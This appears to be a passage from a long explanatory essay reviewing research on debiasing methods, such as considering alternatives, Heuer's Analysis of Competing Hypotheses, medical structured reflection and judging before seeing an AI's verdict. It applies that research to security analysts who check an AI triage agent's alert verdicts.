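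Half the experts then gave their own estimate immediately. Before the others gave theirs, he told them that a friend of his thought the figure was too high (or too low, if it was 2,800) and asked them for arguments against the figure.

| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 marks | 3,563 marks | 1,043 marks |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 marks | 3,130 marks | 347 marks |

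Giving reasons cut the gap by two-thirds, lowering the anchoring index (calculated here from the means) from 0.47 to 0.16. The result is impressive because the experts knew the market and had the car in front of them. But each average comes from only 15 people, and the reduction of 696 marks has a margin of error of about 676. The true reduction could be close to nothing, or large enough to remove the anchor's effect completely.

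Every expert who gave reasons had also heard the friend's opinion, which contradicted the first, and might have moved away from the figure without thinking of any reasons. Mussweiler and colleagues discuss a related possibility, that the question made experts feel free to disagree with a customer. One of their arguments against it is that experts who gave more reasons against the high price made lower estimates. That correlation was modest and not quite statistically significant, and they found no such pattern for the low price.

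A smaller gap also doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for someone selling it to a dealer and 4,500 for someone buying it from one. Giving reasons moved the estimates of those who heard 5,000 slightly closer to the selling price but further from the buying price.

Their second experiment left out the friend and used anchors that participants believed were random. Thirty-one German students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next election and the chance that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the chance was above or below a given figure, 20 per cent for one question and 80 per cent for the other. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and the rest listed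 none. The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question.

| Arguments listed | After 20 per cent | After 80 per cent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Event will happen | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Event will not happen | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved estimates by about half a standard deviation in whichever direction the students had argued. They did not reliably reduce the gap between estimates made under the two anchors, since the smaller gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Contrary arguments seem to have offset the anchor's effect without weakening it.

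Arguing against an anchor can more than cancel its effect. Students who saw 80 per cent and argued against the event ended up at −0.26, lower than the 0.12 of those who saw 20 per cent and argued for it. The groups had only 10 or 11 students each, so the size of the overcorrection is very uncertain. The car experiment couldn't show whether giving reasons removes the anchor's effect or only pushes estimates in the opposite direction, because every expert who gave reasons argued against the figure he had heard.

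Giving one reason against an anchor may be enough to reduce its effect. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which Americans compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The number influenced people who then gave no reason or a reason supporting it, but had no significant effect on those who gave one reason against it.

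Cancelling an anchor's influence always helps if the anchor is a random number, but not necessarily if it is a good verdict. In the invented SOC where "benign" labels are right 95 per cent of the time, suppose that writing down reasons to suspect an attack always triples the analyst's estimated odds that an alert is an attack, whether or not it is. An alert with a 5 per cent chance of being an attack would then seem to have a 14 per cent chance. If a missed attack loses 10 units and a needless escalation loses 1, the analyst would escalate such alerts. Escalating 1,000 of them loses 950 units, whereas closing them all loses 500.

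Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can make a judgement worse if nothing has distorted it. A requirement to consider alternatives in triage therefore needs to do more than make analysts suspicious. The most obvious way is to send them to evidence that shows whether the verdict is right.

### Reasons against one's own answer

An older experiment, reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), tested whether people could become more realistic about their own answers. It used no anchor. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that their choice was correct.

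In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in this way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rate the strength of each reason. They had about three minutes per question. Under the ordinary instructions, they were right 62.9 per cent of the time and their average confidence was 72.0 per cent. When they had to list reasons, they were right 66.9 per cent of the time and their average confidence was 69.7 per cent. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not.

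Everyone had followed the ordinary instructions first, so practice could have contributed. The second experiment, with 200 people, found no sign of a practice effect. It also required much less of participants, who chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons required | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration score without reasons | Calibration score with reasons |
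|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The calibration score is the average squared difference between the probability people stated and how often they were right, so 0 is perfect. In the second experiment, only the group that wrote a reason against its answer improved significantly on this score. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted, and that contrary reasons are the ones that help.

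This conclusion is plausible, but the second experiment supports it less firmly than the abstract implies. The score fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote a contrary reason and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that only the first instruction works. Even in the group that wrote a contrary reason, the fall in overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance.

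Koriat and colleagues also read the reasons people wrote and found that when participants had to give one of each kind, the contrary reason often merely qualified the supporting one. On the REVERSE ticket, this would be like writing "VirusTotal reports detections" as a reason for "malicious" and "but only a few" as the reason against. The objection is true, but it doesn't suggest another explanation. Koriat and colleagues ran another group of 44 people, who gave one reason for each answer before choosing, and found no improvement either. These results give little reason to expect much from a triage form with one box for "malicious" and another for "benign".

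Of the 66 participants who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it, even though they could take as long as they liked and had no queue of alerts.

Writing down an objection didn't mean people took it into account, either. In the first experiment, participants were more confident when they rated their main reason for the chosen answer as strong (a correlation of 0.66), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of their main reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write an objection made people less confident in general, but that they still judged each question by the evidence for their own answer. Lowering confidence in general is a poor way to reduce overconfidence in triage, because analysts need to doubt wrong verdicts more than right ones.

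The volunteers could only search their memories, but an analyst who writes down a good objection can open a log and check it. That could make the same exercise far more useful, or at least make the choice of objection matter. *Known Unknowns* (2015) treats missing evidence as an important influence on confidence in its own right. A form could have the analyst name the most important thing they haven't looked at, which on the REVERSE ticket was the web request. This addresses premature closure without requiring an alternative explanation.

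### The opposite, or any alternative?

In two experiments reported in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people judge new evidence on social issues about which they already have an opinion, and the other tested how they check an impression of someone's personality. A SOC that reminds analysts to be objective would be using the simpler but less effective of these two approaches, if the results carry over to triage.

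Participants could tell from both instructions that the experimenter wanted less bias. If they had only been trying to please, the instruction to be fair should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite. Lord and colleagues also found a benefit when, instead of telling participants to consider the opposite, they used materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable.

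The personality experiment is more relevant to triage because testing an impression involves deciding what evidence to look for, which is where an analyst with confirmation bias goes wrong. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found something similar outside the laboratory. People who had trained with games designed to reduce bias later made better decisions on a case, and the write-ups suggested that this was because they did less one-sided testing of their preferred hypothesis. However, the games gave players personal feedback and repeated practice, which a compulsory text box in a ticketing system would not, so the result supports training analysts more than it supports adding such a box.

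Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative, not just the opposite, would reduce bias, because thinking of one alternative leads people to imagine others. They studied the explanation effect, which is people's tendency to consider an outcome more likely after they have explained how it could happen. In three experiments, some participants explained one hypothetical outcome of an event and others explained two.

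Their proposal suits triage better than the original instruction. The opposite of "malicious" is "benign", which gives an analyst nothing to check, unlike a specific cause such as a crawler requesting an image. By the same reasoning, a stock answer such as "misconfiguration" is unlikely to help, because an analyst who doesn't find it plausible has no reason to imagine how it could have produced the alert.

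Researchers in this field usually treat a change in people's final judgements as evidence that they considered alternatives. The same change could occur if people only became more cautious, without thinking through a second explanation.

### When ten alternatives are worse than two

Research on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that one would have predicted it, suggests that thinking of ten alternatives is not better than thinking of one. The standard advice for reducing this bias is to think of ways the event could have turned out differently, and Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in a review that considering alternative causes of an outcome can reduce it.

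In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) varied how many alternatives people had to think of. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, and they then listed either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won. A control group did not read how the war ended. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the outcome it had read about or, for the control group, to victory by the side named in the question.

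| | Control group | Outcome, no thoughts listed | Outcome, 2 thoughts | Outcome, 10 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | Not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

(In the first experiment, students estimated the chance of the alternative outcome, and the table subtracts this from 100 per cent.)

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised its estimated probability by 10 percentage points. Making students think of ten ways it could have gone differently was supposed to lower the estimate but raised it by another 10 points.

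Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students who had to list ten thoughts managed fewer than nine on average and rated the task 6 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 3 for those who had to list two. They seem to have concluded that if alternatives were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. This conclusion counted against the other side, even though the thoughts they had listed supported it.

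Two related experiments support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that considering alternatives backfired among people who contracted their brow muscles while doing so, which suggests that a feeling of effort is enough to cause a backfire. This effect is surprising, and a SOC shouldn't design anything around it without further testing.

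The evidence against long lists is stronger than the evidence for short ones. In the second experiment on the Gurkha war, listing two thoughts lowered the estimate by only 4 points compared with listing none. With groups of about 20, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 5. Sanna and colleagues point out that students who listed two thoughts did not differ significantly from those who had never learned the outcome, but the students who listed two thoughts also did not differ significantly from those who had learned it and listed none.

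Difficulty in thinking of alternatives can be informative. If an analyst who knows web traffic well tries to think of a harmless cause for an alert and can't, that is some evidence of an attack. A novice's failure to think of one is mostly evidence of inexperience. When a form requires ten explanations, almost everyone will struggle on almost every alert, so the difficulty provides very little evidence about any particular alert.

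A fixed quota is therefore risky even if it is fairly low. In the experiments where contrary reasons helped, people usually gave few. Chapman and Johnson asked for one, as did Koriat's second experiment, and the car experts gave an average of 1.3 reasons against the low price and 2.7 against the high one. Koriat's first experiment asked for every reason people could find but set no target, and they gave about three per question in total. The technique backfired when people were asked for 10 or 12 reasons, and none of these experiments set a target between four and ten.

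For triage, the most defensible approach is to ask the analyst for one specific alternative to the agent's verdict and the evidence that would distinguish the two. Analysts should be able to record "none found" and say what they checked, rather than have to invent an alternative. A second alternative could be optional. It might also help to tell inexperienced analysts on the form that many people find the question difficult, so that they don't take their own difficulty as a sign that the agent must be right.

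## Has requiring alternatives helped intelligence analysts and doctors?

Intelligence agencies and medical schools have asked professionals and students to consider alternatives, using more elaborate methods than the laboratory experiments used. The best-known method in intelligence has not made analysts measurably more accurate. In medicine, going back over the findings for each possible diagnosis seems to help a little, but general warnings about bias mostly don't. None of these studies involved a machine's verdict.

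### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) because he thought confirmation bias led most analysts to premature closure, meaning that they picked the answer they suspected, checked that the evidence supported it, and looked no further. ACH makes analysts compare all the reasonable explanations at once. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. ACH is among the best known of these.

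Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a SOC gets an alert that someone has signed in to an employee's account from a country where it has never been used.

The analyst first lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds. In this invented case, an attacker may have stolen the password, the employee may be travelling, or the employee may be in the office using a VPN, a service that can route a connection through another country. The analyst then lists the evidence, including anything they would expect to see under one of the explanations but don't.

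In the third step, the analyst makes a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then works across each row, asking whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.

| Evidence | Attacker | Travelling | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country is new for this account | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The employee's badge opened the office door ten minutes earlier | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
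| The browser is new for this account | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The address belongs to a home broadband provider | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistencies** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

The fourth step is to delete evidence that doesn't help choose between the explanations. In this example, that removes the first row. The new country triggered the alert, but all three explanations would have produced it. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. He adds that analysts often find that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation fits the others equally well. A security analyst could usefully apply the same test to a triage agent's report, because all five findings listed in support of "malicious" may be unsurprising even if the alert is harmless.

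In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and tries to reject explanations. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies ranks as the most likely. Consistent evidence counts for much less, since anyone can list many facts that fit a reasonable explanation. The attacker explanation therefore ranks first, followed by travel and then the VPN.

The analyst then checks how far this ranking depends on one or two items, reports the likelihood of every explanation, and names future observations that would change the conclusion.

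### What the count leaves out

The ranking could be badly wrong, even though it looks reasonable. Suppose that of every 100 alerts of this kind, attackers cause 1, travel causes 19 and VPNs cause 80. Suppose also that the badge record is 100 times less likely if the employee is travelling than under either of the other explanations (it would still be possible, because a colleague might have borrowed the badge). The other two items are weaker evidence, because people in the office sometimes change browsers and some VPNs use home broadband addresses. The table multiplies the base rates by the relative likelihood of each item, assuming the items are independent under each explanation.

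| | Attacker | Travelling | VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 100 alerts | 1 | 19 | 80 |
| Relative likelihood of the badge record | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative likelihood of the new browser | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relative likelihood of the home address | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 12 | 1.14 | 80 |
| Probability | 13% | 1% | 86% |

The VPN, which the count put last, is by far the most likely explanation. The count is wrong partly because it leaves out base rates. But even if the three explanations had been equally common, travel would have had a probability of only about 0.5 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the VPN. The count puts travel ahead of the VPN because the one nearly conclusive objection to travel counts half as much as the two weak objections to the VPN.

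An attack is still likely enough to justify escalating if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless escalation. If attackers caused only 1 in 1,000 of these alerts, the probability of an attack would be about 1.4 per cent and the analyst should close the alert, even though the matrix would be the same.

Heuer anticipated some of this. He says the count gives only a rough ranking, tells analysts to reconsider how much each item matters, and insists that they make the decision themselves rather than read it off the matrix. He also says analysts may replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. This accounts for the strength of the evidence but not for base rates.

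ACH can also encourage double counting. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment that gave people using ACH two clues that always occurred together. Participants tended to rate the clues as if they were separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

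The most informative trial of ACH tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had already reported the questionnaire from the same trial, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

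The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day of ACH training before the task and the other half to take it afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given each tribe's share of the population, 12 clues about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and the percentage of each tribe that fitted each clue. If the clues are independent, the most likely tribe under Bayes' rule was the Conda, at 46 per cent.

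| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how well clues distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

(Some rows have fewer than 25 people because the researchers could not score everyone's answers.)

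The ACH group was no more accurate than the control group, but the groups were so small that the difference in correct choices has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. In the questionnaire, the ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 points and the control group's by 21, a difference that could also be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33.

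The man could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals in both groups were far higher. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100, which improved accuracy more than the training did. The average error over both groups fell from 23 points to 15, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

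ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly.

One reason may be that analysts neglected base rates. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the clues alone supported it. By this calculation, the clues supported the Conda and the Acanda about equally, and the Conda were much more likely only because they were a much larger tribe. An analyst who followed ACH well could therefore have weighed the clues correctly and still chosen the wrong tribe.

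The researchers told the control group to consider the likelihood of every explanation, identify the most useful clues, and state why they had rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of the 25 analysts in this group drew a matrix without being taught to. The trial therefore compared ACH with a simpler requirement to consider alternatives, not with ordinary work. It found no sign that ACH improves on the simpler instruction, and it can't show whether that instruction helped.

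### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, so accuracy may not be the only fair test. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early experiment designed to resemble real analysis more closely than the usual abstract tasks. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary of the published version, ACH made people without analytic experience less likely to interpret new evidence in favour of their first explanation. It had no such effect on experienced people, partly because they were less biased to begin with, and it did not make participants more willing to change their minds. The experiment divided only 24 people among four conditions, so it is weak evidence for either the benefit or its absence. Some of the control participants also already knew ACH and may have used it.

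Martha Whitesmith later tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed one.

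A larger trial with 191 law students was closer to triage because the students looked for evidence as well as judging it. They read about a suspect who appeared guilty and then chose questions to investigate. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. The two groups also rated his guilt similarly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. As in the trial with the tribes, both groups received some help, so the result can't show whether both kinds of training worked or neither did.

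Newer experiments suggest that Heuer's layout may not be the best. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff two explanations and 12 pieces of evidence, already labelled consistent or inconsistent. One explanation had more supporting evidence, but the other scored better once evidence against was also counted. With Heuer's layout, 62 per cent chose the explanation with more supporting evidence. With explanations in the rows and evidence in the columns, 39 per cent did. The difference has a margin of error of about 19 points and the researchers did not preregister the study, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone redesigns a form based on it.

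They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all of whom used Heuer's layout. Only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 66 per cent weighed evidence on both sides. ACH may therefore target a bias that many analysts don't have. But because the evidence was already labelled, participants didn't have to judge whether it fitted a hypothesis, and that is the stage at which bias may do most harm. Adding up the labels correctly won't much help an analyst who has already misread harmless requests as consistent with an attack.

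### The case for ACH

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a comparison by Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant, who found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods. One favourable study is a weak basis for training whole agencies in ACH, particularly since later experiments have not found a similar improvement in accuracy.

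Another defence is that the tests are too artificial. The tribe task gave analysts exact percentages that they knew to be true, while real intelligence contains vague reports from unreliable people. Karvetski and Mandel tried to answer this by describing evidence with words such as "likely" and with codes for how reliable each source was. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether suspects belonged to gangs, with or without ACH software.

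There was no longer an objectively correct probability, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's answers were consistent with each other and with their own interpretation of the evidence. The ACH group did no better on any of these measures. It also tended to treat a 50 per cent chance that a claim was true as support for the claim, even though that favours neither side. If this also happens in triage, an explanation could gain some support merely because it appears in the agent's report. However, the participants were not professional analysts, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

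Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. That argument is reasonable for the steps that weigh evidence, but not for the first step, listing the possible explanations. The tribe task supplied all four possible answers, and nearly every analyst in both groups considered them all. In real work, the correct explanation may not occur to anyone, and a group of colleagues listing possibilities might find it. None of the larger trials tested this step, although it is probably the part of ACH most relevant to a requirement to consider alternatives.

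Defenders of ACH could also argue that analysts didn't apply it properly. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts in the tribe trial ranked explanations by inconsistencies alone, as ACH requires, and most counted supporting evidence as well. Dhami and colleagues think this was sensible, because supporting evidence does carry information. They also mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Even the British defence ministry departs from the method in its handbook, by telling analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence is and add up the scores. ACH might work better if people followed it perfectly, but analysts in a SOC would depart from it too.

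The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that structured methods are meant to improve teamwork and document analysts' reasoning as well as increase accuracy. A reviewer can learn more from a matrix than from a ticket that reads "malicious, host isolated". But nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would sometimes misunderstand the decision.

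Training in probability may be a better use of the time. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 study in which analysts judged the probabilities of two explanations and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent made choices that matched their own probability judgments in all eight problems. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, 83 per cent did. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, but none of the experiments described here found a comparable improvement from ACH.

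### Going back over the patient's findings

Doctors have a similar procedure called *structured reflection*. After making an initial diagnosis, the doctor rereads the case and lists the findings that support the diagnosis, the findings that contradict it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then names other possible diagnoses, makes the same lists for each, and ranks them all. Unlike Heuer's count, this procedure lets the doctor weigh supporting evidence and treat one finding as more important than several others.

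In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested structured reflection on 36 doctors in Rotterdam who were in their first or second year of internal medicine training. The doctors first judged whether suggested diagnoses fitted a set of cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, half of which looked like cases from the first part but had a different cause. A recently seen diagnosis can affect a doctor much as an anchor does, through *availability bias*, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes easily to mind.

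The second-year doctors did worse on the look-alike cases than on the others, but the first-year doctors did not. When the doctors reviewed the look-alike cases using structured reflection, their diagnoses improved. This is good evidence that doctors can recover from a misleading first impression without new information.

This result is weaker evidence for the procedure itself. The doctors reflected only after giving a quick answer, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time or a second look. They also reflected only on cases the researchers had chosen as potentially misleading. On ordinary cases, where most first answers are right, a second look can correct fewer errors and is more likely to be spent on an answer that should not change. Most SOC alerts are ordinary in this sense.

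### Warnings, lessons and checklists

Telling doctors to be careful does not seem to have the same effect. In a 2014 study, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told one group of Canadian doctors in training to work quickly and another to be thorough and think carefully. The second group took longer but was no more accurate.

The same year, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students on emergency placements about specific biases and ways to counter them, such as looking for a second problem after finding the first. This was a form of cognitive forcing, but students had to remember to use it. In a controlled trial with 191 students, about half of each group, trained and untrained, looked for the second problem in cases that had one. The training apparently did little to prevent premature closure, even though it covered that mistake.

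Mamede's results may differ from those of these studies because structured reflection requires doctors to match particular findings to particular diagnoses. A doctor who remembers a lesson about premature closure and agrees with it may still not know which finding to reconsider. A SOC banner that reads "Beware of automation bias" would have the same weakness.

Some checklists fall between the two. One, called TWED, asks doctors to consider *threats* to life or limb, to ask "*What* if I am wrong? What else?", and to check whether they have enough *evidence* and whether tiredness or other *dispositional* factors are affecting them. In *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019) studied it with 11 doctors and 15 medical students in Malaysia, who had the checklist on their phones for three months and then discussed it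 in groups.

One doctor described a patient who seemed to have an ordinary respiratory infection but was in a wheelchair. The doctor asked "What else could this be?" and then asked the family about the wheelchair. They said the patient had suddenly become unable to walk about two hours earlier. Asking what else it could be worked because it drew attention to the wheelchair, which the first diagnosis did not explain, and because the doctor then sought more information.

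People are more likely to remember stories like this than the occasions when the question led to a needless X-ray. Chew and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure accuracy. One of them also taught the participants about the checklist and sat in on the discussions, which may have discouraged criticism. The doctors said they used all four questions after the first examination, but at other times they mostly asked "What else?" when things did not turn out as expected. Waiting until then is a poor safeguard against premature closure, which does most harm when nothing seems wrong.

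Chew and colleagues also cite classroom experiments with better results. In one, final-year students who used TWED listed more relevant diagnoses. In another, doctors who used a checklist to reconsider their first diagnosis were more accurate, particularly on complex or unusual cases.

Systematic reviews suggest modest benefits. In 2016, Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found that guided reflection helped most consistently, while results for cognitive forcing were mixed. In 2022, Staal and colleagues combined 29 studies of reasoning tools and estimated an average improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations, after excluding three studies in which people had practised with the tool first. A gain of that size means that a typical person using a tool would do better than about 58 per cent of people working without one. Staal and colleagues could not identify what made some tools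 work better than others, so the apparent advantage of guided reflection remains uncertain. Most of this research used written cases, in which someone had already collected the important findings.

### Poor thinking or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why doctors make these mistakes. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, argues that many errors come from a faulty process, in which the doctor knows enough to reach the right diagnosis but accepts a quick impression instead. Norman and others argue that the main cause is missing knowledge. They say doctors miss a condition because they don't know it well enough to recognise it or tell it apart from similar ones, and that the error looks like premature closure only in hindsight.

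If Croskerry is right, a prompt to list alternatives should help competent people who have answered too quickly, and a general lesson about bias should help with many kinds of case. If Norman is right, a prompt should achieve little, because people who know the condition will usually have thought of it already and the rest can't list it. They should benefit more from learning which findings distinguish one condition from another.

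The evidence supports parts of both positions. The knowledge view would predict the results of Sherbino's trial and of Norman's comparison of quick and careful doctors, as well as the low scores of Al Essa's students on cases with no misleading finding. But the doctors in Rotterdam improved after reflecting, without learning anything new about the diseases, so they must have had knowledge that they had not applied. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain why recent cases misled the second-year doctors but not the first-years.

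A later experiment by Mamede and colleagues supports the knowledge view more directly. The researchers had some doctors practise comparing diseases that look alike, focusing on the findings that distinguish them, before exposing the doctors to a misleading recent case. The practice made them less likely to repeat the recent diagnosis when it was wrong. Better knowledge had protected them against a bias in their thinking, which suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than the dispute implies.

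A trial could separate them more clearly by asking people who gave a wrong answer to list alternatives. If someone lists the correct explanation and then changes their answer, they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. If they don't list it, the researcher can supply it and let them look at the evidence again. People who then get the answer right could recognise the explanation but couldn't think of it. Those who still get it wrong don't know how to test it, so a longer list won't help them.

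Security analysts would probably differ in the same way. On the REVERSE ticket, an experienced analyst who had seen harmless filenames trigger detection rules might think of that explanation when asked only "What else could this be?" A student in the first month of the job might never have seen that happen, and would have nothing better to write than "misconfiguration".

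## Does it help to judge the case before seeing the verdict?

Even an analyst who can't think of another explanation can usually say whether a request looks like an attack. A SOC could ask for that answer before it shows the agent's verdict. In several experiments, people who judged first followed the machine less often. This prevents some errors when the machine is wrong but causes others when it is right, and in two recent medical experiments, people who judged first were no more accurate overall than people who saw the machine's answer first.

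### What a first judgement preserves

If an analyst calls an alert benign after reading the agent's benign verdict, other people can't tell how much of that conclusion came from the log, and the analyst probably can't either. A judgement recorded before seeing the verdict comes from the evidence alone, so it is an independent second opinion. It is most valuable when the analyst and the agent make different mistakes, because they will then often disagree about an alert that one of them has got wrong.

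The Microsoft phishing trial suggests that if the agent labels 800 emails benign and 40 of them are attacks, analysts who haven't seen the labels would flag about 299 of the emails, including 33 of the attacks. About one in nine of these disagreements would be an attack, compared with one in 20 of all the emails labelled benign.

If the SOC escalated all 299, it would catch about 11 more attacks than if analysts saw the verdict from the start, but it would also raise about 160 more false alarms. If the analysts instead deferred to the agent every time, they would miss all 40 attacks and their first judgement would be wasted. Judging first works best if a disagreement prompts the analyst to find out who is right. On the REVERSE ticket, an analyst who had recorded "benign" and then read "malicious" would have had a good reason to check the agent's evidence against the web request.

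The first judgement is useful even when the analyst changes it, because a SOC needs both answers to calculate the stricter measures of reliance.

### Clinging to one's own answer

People who have already answered may instead give good advice too little weight, a tendency psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not all the reasons for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. This may also explain the low average weight of advice. An analyst may also be reluctant to reverse an answer that a manager can see.

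A triage agent's written rationale gives the analyst some of the machine's reasons, so it might reduce this discounting. It could also make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

Bad advice can still mislead people who judge the case first. The doctors in Chanda's dermatology experiment all answered alone before seeing CORA's answer, and they still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether the order made this mistake more or less common.

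### Two early experiments

Much of the interest in making people think before they accept a machine's answer goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. One condition had no AI, and two showed a simulated AI's recommendation and explanation immediately. In the other three, which used cognitive forcing, people had to ask for the recommendation, wait for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

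People followed wrong recommendations less often with cognitive forcing than with the two ordinary designs. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater on average for people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning they like mentally demanding tasks. If SOC analysts are similar, the ones who most dislike checking the agent's work may benefit least from being required to do it.

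The main comparison grouped the three forcing designs together, and only one of them required people to judge first. A delay could help for a different reason, by giving people time to study the picture. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some kind of interruption helps than that judging first does.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, and others recorded a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it as less useful. They took no longer to do the task, which surprised the researchers.

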